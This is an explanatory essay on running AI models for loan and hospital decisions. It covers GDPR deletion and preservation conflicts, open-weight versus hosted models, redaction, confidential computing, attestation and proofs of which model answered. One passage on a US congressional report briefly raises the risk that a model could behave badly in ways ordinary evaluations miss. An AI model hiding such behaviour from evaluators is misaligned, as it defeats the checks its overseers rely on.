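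The entries that remain may also identify the applicant. If the chain shows a refusal at 14:52 on a day when a small branch handled only one application, a colleague who saw the applicant there can work out that the entry is about her. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation say that the risk of identification usually grows over time, and recommend rechecking it periodically.

After deletion, the lender can still use the chain to prove that nobody has altered the other records, but it can no longer audit the roof-loan decision, because a hash can't restore the deleted record. The conflict is unavoidable here, and the lender has to resolve it by choosing a deletion date it can justify.

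### Four requests in one week

Suppose the lender that refused the roof loan is Irish and receives four letters in the same week, 14 months after the refusal. Two are from the applicant, who asks for the reasons in one and for the deletion of her data in the other. The third is from the supervisor, which is reviewing the lender's use of AI and wants it to rerun her case. The fourth is from an Irish court hearing another applicant's discrimination claim, and it orders the lender to preserve its records of all refusals from the quarter in which she was refused.

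| Request | What the lender owes | What takes priority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons | An explanation of her case and a copy of her data, normally within a month | The lender answers before it deletes anything it needs for the answer |
| Deletion | Erasure of whatever no legal duty or claim requires, and an explanation of what it keeps | The court order and the supervisor's legal powers prevail for the records they cover |
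| Replay | The stored record and a rerun of the lender's own software, plus a new model run if one is necessary and possible | The deletion request doesn't block a replay that the supervisor has legal power to demand |
| Preservation | A stop to the deletion of every record the order covers, and of the keys that open them | The order prevails over deletion until the court lifts it |

Only the deletion request conflicts with the other three. The lender should deal with the court order first, because it can't undo a deletion. Preserving the files is not enough if an automatic process destroys the applicant's key that night. The hold should also cover only the records subject to the order. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder, one active hold postpones every erasure in the system, so an order about one quarter's refusals would delay the deletion of thousands of unrelated people's data.

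This preservation order should come under the exceptions in Article 17(3) for legal obligations and legal claims, although the article doesn't mention such orders. If a New York court issued the order, the lender couldn't rely on American law as the legal obligation. It would have to show that it needed the records for a legal claim and that any later disclosure complied with the transfer rules.

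The applicant can still get part of what she asked for. The lender should take her off its marketing list and delete any copies in test systems that the order doesn't cover. Within a month, it must tell her what it is keeping and why, and that she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. Meanwhile, it should block ordinary staff from opening her file. Once the court lifts the order, the lender must reconsider her request. If no other duty or claim requires the record, it destroys her key.

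The lender can meet her request for reasons more easily because the record still exists. Her right to an explanation of the system's logic depends on how far the score determined the refusal. Either way, she can ask for a copy of her personal data, including the summary and the "high" rating. Once she has read the copy, the lender should ask whether she still wants everything deleted, because she will need the same records if she decides to sue.

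The lender can immediately give the supervisor the recorded prompt, the answer and the score calculation. If the provider has retired the snapshot, the lender must say so and hand over the results of any repeated runs it stored before the shutdown. Running the statements through the successor model would send the applicant's data out again and would show only how that model rates her today.

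## Ways to use a model without exposing case data

The most direct way for the lender to keep the bank statements private is to run the model on its own machines. If it has to rely on an outside company, it can restrict where the model runs, remove details from the statements before sending them, or use hardware that hides them from the company's staff. It can also ask for a cryptographic proof of which model rated the statements, which would help an auditor but wouldn't stop the company from reading the data.

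### An open-weight model on the lender's own machines

The lender downloads the model's weights file, checks that its hash matches the one the developer published, and loads it onto its own GPUs. It then points its software to an internal address instead of the provider's, so the prompts and answers stay on its own systems. The download needs care because some older file formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. The American delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it validates model files with hashes and permits only secure formats, according to Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*.

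No outside company receives the case data, so the lender needs neither a processor contract nor a transfer tool. That changes if a contractor in another country maintains the machines remotely and can open the files.

The weights stay the same until the lender replaces them. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* contrasts this with Anthropic's retirement of two hosted Claude models in June 2026, when every application that used them had to switch or stop working. To replay a run, the lender also has to keep the program that runs the model, the GPU drivers, the settings and at least one GPU of the same type. With deterministic serving, it can then reproduce the text behind a refusal word for word, even years later. Once the last of those GPUs fails, the same weights will run on newer chips, but with different rounding, which might change the summaries. A supervisor could still learn that the model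 rates the roof loan "high" in about 37 of 100 runs.

The lender can also log the model's full reasoning and the probability of each rating, which many providers withhold. To measure how much the union subscription affects the rating, it can run a thousand altered versions of the statements overnight for little more than the price of the electricity. But it can't trace a bias to its source, because developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data secret.

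When a small lender runs its own model, most of the cost is for idle machines. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications a month, each with 30,000 tokens of statements, or 300 million tokens altogether. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* gives a price of about $0.40 per million tokens for performance comparable to GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. An outside service at that price would cost about $120 a month. Eight GPUs at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $17,500 a month and process an average of only 114 tokens a second, far below their capacity. A smaller model on one GPU would cost about $2,200 a month. The lender would also have to handle security and updates, and have someone available to restart the service on weekends.

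### How far open-weight models lag

The usual reason for sending data outside is that only an outside model is good enough. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests.

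On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and these gaps grow by a day every day until someone publishes better weights.

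Public benchmarks may overstate how well open-weight models perform relative to closed ones. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. A lender's files are also private, so the lag on them may be closer to the larger figure.

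The lender also has to be able to run the model. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the configuration Mozilla lists for serving it needs at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, also found that the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points behind the leader on a general index, and the best that fits on one GPU was 23 points behind. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this gap.

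Business Standard reports that, in Mozilla's July figures, open-weight models nearly matched proprietary models in general knowledge and following instructions. Proprietary models still led in reasoning, complex agent tasks and finding facts in long texts. The roof lender, whose model reads six months of bank statements, may therefore notice the gap more than a company that uses a model to write short letters.

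Even so, the claim looks weak for loans. Open-weight models lag behind a frontier that keeps moving, but the standard for "good enough" stays fixed. If an outside model from early 2026 could read bank statements well enough, an open-weight model of similar general ability probably exists by now, though it may not fit on the lender's server.

Only a test on the lender's own files can settle this. Suppose experienced officers have established the right rating for 400 old files, and the outside model gets 376 of them right and the in-house model 368, a difference of two percentage points. Suppose also that the outside model alone was right on 16 files and the in-house model alone was right on eight. If the models were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so the lender would need to test more files before it could justify sending data out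 for the sake of accuracy.

### The American report on Chinese models

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which creates a political risk for American companies that use them. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on these models. The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that models are harder to trace than equipment because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

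*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the report's 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also want an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the AI components in a product. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* adds that the ban would cover federal information systems and build on an order that already keeps DeepSeek's models out of federal civilian agencies. Congress has not enacted the recommendations.

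A model on the lender's own machines can't send bank statements to Beijing by itself. Its weights are only numbers, and the lender controls the software and the network around them. The model could still behave badly in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, a risk the report also raises. Uren finds this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and thinks the same is true of any AI system. He is probably right about a model that only returns a rating, but an agent that can run code or send messages deserves more caution, wherever its developer is based.

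An American bank should still take the report seriously when choosing a model, because the US government counts financial services as critical infrastructure. If the bank switched later, it would have to test and document the new model from the beginning.

Chinese developers and regulators may also reduce the supply of Chinese weights. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that a draft Chinese rule could restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" models. Neither change would disable weights that a lender has already downloaded. But some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so the lender should keep a copy of the licence with the weights.

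### Regional and dedicated hosting

A lender that doesn't want to run its own machines can pay a provider to process its data in a chosen region. The lender's software sends each request to an address in Frankfurt, for example, and the provider promises by contract to run the model there. This can add little to the price. In late 2025, Anthropic's newest models cost 10% more through Amazon's regional addresses than through its global ones, which can send a request wherever there is spare capacity.

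With dedicated hosting, the provider also reserves machines for one customer, so the roof loan request is no longer batched with other companies' requests. It is still batched with the lender's other requests, so the answers can vary with the lender's workload unless the provider offers deterministic serving.

Regional hosting keeps the computation in a chosen region, but data held by an American provider can still be subject to American law. In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain the French public-sector data his company hosted, although he said this had never happened. Regional hosting also doesn't keep a model available for longer, since the provider can retire a snapshot in any region.

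The lender can largely avoid both problems by renting GPUs from a European cloud company and running an open-weight model on them. The lender then decides when to retire the model, and American authorities have less power over the cloud company, provided it has no American parent or operations. The lender still needs a processor contract, because the cloud company handles the data and its administrators could in principle read the statements from the machines' memory. This is probably the most practical way to keep the weights for a lender that can't justify its own server room.

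### Redacting the statements before they leave

Redaction software usually works in four steps:

1. It detects identifying details, using fixed patterns for items such as account numbers and a small language model for names in free text.
2. It replaces each detail with a code, and uses the same code every time that detail occurs.
3. It stores the codes and the original details in a mapping table, which stays with the lender.
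4. When the answer comes back, it replaces the codes with the original details.

Names can be replaced with codes before the text goes to the model, so "Transfer from Aoife Byrne, dinner, €38" becomes "Transfer from PERSON_3, dinner, €38". If the model's summary mentions two payments from PERSON_3, the code is changed back so that the loan officer sees Aoife Byrne's name. Changing it back can fail if the model alters the code, for instance by writing "the third person".

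Detection tools miss some identifying details. Suppose a lender's tool matches the 91% detection rate that Deußer and colleagues reported, each file contains 50 identifying details, and each miss is independent of the others. The average file would be sent with four or five details still readable, and fewer than 1% of files ($0.91^{50}$) would have none. The lender can catch more of the applicant's own details, because it already knows her name, address and account number and can search for them. Most of the remaining misses would concern other people, such as her friends and her doctor.

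Replacing real names with realistic substitutes reduces the harm if the software misses a name. If it changes Aoife Byrne to Niamh Walsh instead of PERSON_3, someone who steals the file can't easily tell which names are real. But the model may react to what a name suggests about someone's sex or origin, so the lender would have to test whether the choice of substitutes affects the ratings.

The rest of the text can still reveal who a person is. In 2023, Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich had GPT-4 guess attributes such as place of residence, age and income from people's Reddit comments, and its first guess was right about 85% of the time. Many guesses were still right after commercial software had removed the obvious identifiers. Models have since improved a great deal, so these results probably understate the risk.

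The model loses the least accuracy if the lender keeps the dates and amounts and replaces only the descriptions with categories, so that a line reads "1 March, rent, €1,150". A small open-weight model on one GPU could categorize the transactions, remove the pharmacy bills and the union subscription, and pass the remaining ledger to a stronger model run by an outside provider. The lender would still need the processor contract and, for a provider abroad, the transfer tool.

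### Hardware that hides data from its operator

*Confidential computing* uses chip features to keep a machine's operator from reading data, even while the model is processing it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on a server with Intel processors and eight Nvidia GPUs. The model runs in a virtual machine, a separate section of the server with its own operating system. The processor encrypts that section's memory with keys that the cloud company's software never receives, so an administrator who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. The hardware also encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPUs.

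Before sending anything, the lender has to verify that it is dealing with such a machine, through a procedure called *remote attestation*. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software it loads and signs the result with a key that the lender can trace to Intel. The GPU produces a separate signed report. The lender's software checks both signatures and compares the hash with the value it expects. If these checks pass, it encrypts the statements so that only this virtual machine can open them, then sends them.

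A correct hash shows which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. The attestation will be valid even if the program writes every prompt, including the bank statements, to a log outside the protected memory. Someone therefore has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the hash matches. A provider could publish this code while keeping the weights secret.

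Attestation could also improve the lender's audit trail, which so far records only the model's name. The attested program can hash the weights as it loads them and create a signing key inside the protected memory. It then signs each answer together with the hashes of the prompt and the weights. For the roof loan, the lender would have signed evidence that a particular set of weights returned "high" for a particular prompt. If the hash of the weights later changed, the lender would know that it was using a different model. The signed record would not explain why the model chose "high", and the lender could replay the case only while someone kept the weights.

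How much protection slows a system down depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid compared the same server with and without protection. With protection, a well-configured system answered 1–3% fewer requests in the same time, while standard software answered 30–40% fewer. This is mainly because each command from the processor to the GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer. A test program that sent about 181 commands for every step took 2.41 times as long with protection. When it bundled them into a single package, it took only 4% longer.

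Yin and Wang (2026) are less optimistic in *The Serialized Bridge*. They measured losses of 13–27% on similar hardware, although the GPU's own arithmetic ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, and they also blame the connection between processor and GPU. Both pairs of researchers work for companies that sell confidential computing, and NVIDIA, which reports minimal overhead on its latest chips, sells the GPUs. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) at ETH Zurich found losses of 4–8% on the older H100 GPU in *Confidential LLM Inference*. *EnclaveX* (2026) found no further slowdown from its own attestation layer.

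Even a 27% loss would require only about 37% more machines for the same work, which many lenders could afford. Replays may slow down more if the lender keeps several old models and loads them as needed. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites research in which switching between models took longer with protection.

Security is a bigger concern than speed. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the protection works, but attackers have broken similar protection. In October 2025, academic researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that the processor uses to sign attestations. With those keys, an attacker can pass off an unprotected machine, even one with Nvidia GPUs, as a protected one. Intel and AMD don't promise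 protection against physical attacks of this kind.

The company that runs the data centre always has physical access to its machines. Confidential computing therefore protects the statements well against a curious administrator or a remote intruder, but less well against a company that a government has ordered to cooperate. Such government-ordered access is the main concern in European data transfer law, and it is unsettled whether confidential computing would count as a sufficient safeguard.

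Signatures can also become easier to forge over time. On 2 December 2026, American security agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies see no immediate and widespread threat, but CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes a push to replace older methods. A lender that stores attestations for five years should submit their hashes to an outside timestamping service now. If someone later learns to forge the signatures, the timestamps will still show which attestations existed before then.

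### Proof that a stated model gave the answer

With confidential computing, the lender has to trust the makers of the chips. A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics instead. The provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then calculates a proof that a model with those weights produces this output from this prompt. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

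This is useful only because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying $A$ by $B$ gives $C$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The checker picks two random numbers, say $r=(1,2)$, and calculates $Br=(17,23)$ and then $A(Br)=(63,143)$. If the claim is right, $Cr$ must give the same result, and it does. If the provider had put 51 instead of 50, $Cr$ would be $(63,145)$ and the check would fail. A wrong table can pass by luck, but this is very unlikely if the checker picks from a large range of numbers.

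Multiplying two tables of 4,096 rows and columns the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while checking the result takes about 50 million. Proof systems combine related checks with cryptography that hides the model's weights.

Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's system zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over about 2,000 tokens, and a few seconds to check the proof. If the time grows in proportion to the text, the 30,000 tokens in the roof-loan file would take more than three hours. Researchers have since published faster methods, but even a hundredfold speedup would mean about two minutes per file, for a model much smaller than the leading ones. Proof systems also typically need whole-number arithmetic, so the provider has to convert the model first, which can slightly change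 its answers.

The provider still reads the statements, because it needs them to run the model. *Homomorphic encryption* would prevent this by computing directly on encrypted data. Chrapek and colleagues estimate that it takes up to 10,000 times the computing resources of ordinary computing. They report that simple image recognition takes minutes, and they consider the method impractical for language models.

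If the lender ran the model itself, it could use a proof to show an outside auditor that its committed model rated the applicant's statements "high", without giving the auditor the statements. The auditor would still have no evidence that the rating was right.

Statistical checks need much less computation than proofs. In TOPLOC, a method that Ong and colleagues published in 2025, the provider stores a fingerprint of the model's intermediate results, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same weights later runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, which is faster than generating the answer token by token. The checker then compares the intermediate results with the fingerprint, allowing for rounding differences. In the researchers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format without a false alarm. If the weights are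 secret, only the provider or an auditor with access to them can run the check.

Suppose such an auditor rechecks 100 of the lender's 10,000 requests in a month, chosen at random, and the provider had used a cheaper model for one request in ten. The probability that all 100 checks would miss this is

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$$

or about 0.003%. That is excellent evidence about the service as a whole, but there was only a 1% chance that the auditor checked the roof loan. To make a later check of her case possible, the provider would have to keep the fingerprints of all requests, and the weights, until the applicant could no longer sue. The lender would have to keep the prompt and the answer.

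### Choosing for a loan and for an emergency room

| Arrangement | Explanation | Replay | Audit | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house open-weight model | Full working, probabilities and as many tests as the lender wants | For as long as it keeps the weights, software and hardware | Complete records under its own control | None, unless someone abroad can open the data |
| Regional or dedicated hosting | Only what the provider returns | Until the provider retires the model | Its own log and any audit rights in the contract | None if access stays in the region, but foreign legal reach remains |
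| Redaction before sending | May suffer if the software removes relevant details | With the same redacted text, while the model is available | The log shows exactly what left, but the mapping table needs protection | A transfer tool is still necessary for a provider abroad |
| Confidential computing | No improvement | Depends on who keeps the weights | Signed evidence of the program, weights, prompt and answer | Adds a safeguard, but its legal effect is unsettled |
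| Cryptographic proof | No improvement | Confirms the original run, but can't produce a new one | Strong evidence of which weights gave the answer | No improvement, since the provider reads the data |

The roof lender's applicants don't need an answer within seconds, and bank statements have a fairly regular format, so the lender could use an open-weight model that fits on one server to extract the income, fixed costs and returned payments, then apply its own scoring rules. If it can't run a server, it could run the same model on GPUs rented from a European cloud company. If its own tests showed that an outside model was clearly better, it could send that model the redacted ledger, perhaps only for scores close to the cut-off. A cryptographic proof for every loan would cost far more than it is worth, because the lender can hash its own weights file.

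A hospital in Lyon that uses a model to rank emergency patients has less choice about where to run it. A nurse types a note, and the model suggests how urgent the case is. The answer has to arrive within seconds, even when the internet connection fails, which favours running the model on a machine in the hospital. The hospital would need a second machine in case the first breaks, and nurses who can still rank patients when both are down.

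Redaction works poorly on these notes. A note might read "fell off a ladder at 14:10, on blood thinners since heart surgery in May", and almost every detail in it affects the urgency. The software could replace the times with intervals, such as "40 minutes before arrival", without losing much, but removing the mention of a rare disease would hide something the doctor needs to know.

If the hospital can't run its own machines, it could host an open-weight model with a French company and use confidential computing to stop the company's administrators from reading the notes. French law requires outside hosts of patient data to be specially certified, which limits the choice of companies.

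The quality gap may also matter more here than for the loan. If tests on old notes showed that a proprietary model recognised three more heart attacks in every 1,000 patients than the best model the hospital could run, keeping the notes in-house would harm some patients. The hospital would then have good reason to use the outside model, with the strictest hosting and retention terms it could get, and to repeat the comparison whenever a better open-weight model appeared.
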